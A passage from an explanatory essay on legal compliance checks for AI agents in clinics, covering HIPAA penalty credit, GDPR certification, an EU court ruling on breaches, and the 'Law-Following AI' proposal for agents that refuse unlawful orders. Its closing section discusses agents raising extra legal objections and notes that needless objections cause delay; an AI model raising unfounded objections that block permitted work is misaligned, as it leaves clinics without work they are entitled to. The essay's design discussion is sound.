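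Self-driving cars raise a similar problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua turned the vague duty to drive carefully into formulas for safe distances. They wanted the formulas to match how people interpret the law without making cars drive so defensively that they block traffic. A car can obey every speed limit by staying parked, but a hospital can't always comply with the law by withholding information, because patients and authorities have legal rights to some of it.

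### What legal credit does a clinic get?

A clinic that passes every check can still have broken the law, but passing can reduce the consequences. Under a 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, a 2009 US law on health technology, HHS must consider an organisation's "recognized security practices" when it sets penalties, ends audits or negotiates remedies. The organisation must show that the practices were in place for at least the previous 12 months. They include standards developed under the NIST Act and practices that HHS and the health industry developed under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015.

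A gate could be part of such a programme, for example as its access control, but installing one is not enough to qualify. The amendment concerns the Security Rule, so it would not help a clinic whose well-protected agent violated the Privacy Rule by sending a patient's psychotherapy notes to the cardiologist without authorisation.

HIPAA's ordinary penalty rules give credit for any kind of care. Penalties are lowest when an organisation did not know of a violation and could not have known with reasonable diligence, and highest for wilful neglect. If there was no wilful neglect and the organisation corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known, HHS cannot impose a penalty (§ 160.410). A gate that records its own mistakes helps a clinic meet that deadline. The record can also hurt the clinic if alerts go unread, because they could be evidence that it should have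 known much earlier.

The GDPR lets industry associations write codes of conduct and accredited bodies certify processing operations (Articles 40 to 43). A controller may use either as part of its evidence of compliance, and regulators must consider them when deciding on a fine. But certification does not reduce the controller's responsibility to comply (Article 42(4)), and a certificate lasts at most three years. A vendor's certificate for its gate therefore helps a hospital answer questions about security, but it does not show that the hospital has chosen the right legal basis.

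In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023), hackers had obtained data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not show that security measures were inadequate. The controller must prove that they were appropriate, and a court must examine them in substance. A clinic therefore doesn't automatically violate the GDPR's security requirements when a check wrongly allows one action, and a long record of passes isn't enough to show that it complies. Good evidence would include the reasons for each check, its measured errors and what the clinic did about them.

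### Agents that consider the law themselves

A fixed gate can't catch a legal problem that nobody anticipated, but an agent that knows the law might. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to violate a broad set of laws, even when the person they work for orders it. It warns that agents could otherwise become perfectly obedient accomplices, without the fear of punishment that restrains human employees. It also suggests that the law could impose duties on agents directly without granting them rights, which would be a large change from HIPAA and the GDPR.

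Such an agent could address several causes of the gap. It might recall the rules on addiction treatment records when the clinic's list of laws omits them, or notice that a court has vacated the rule behind a check. If asked to transfer 1.6 million records for "direct care", it might have pointed out that testing an app isn't direct care.

The agent would still have to interpret open terms. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models reach different verdicts when judging the same case under the same written rule. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the verdicts more consistent, as did giving the models instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. Consistency makes an agent easier to predict, but the models could all adopt Linklaters' interpretation and the regulator could still adopt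 the National Data Guardian's.

A clinic can use both methods if the agent, like a model that judges subjective terms, may only add objections to those raised by the written tests. Lawyers would review each added objection, and the clinic would have to measure how many they uphold, because needless objections cause delay.
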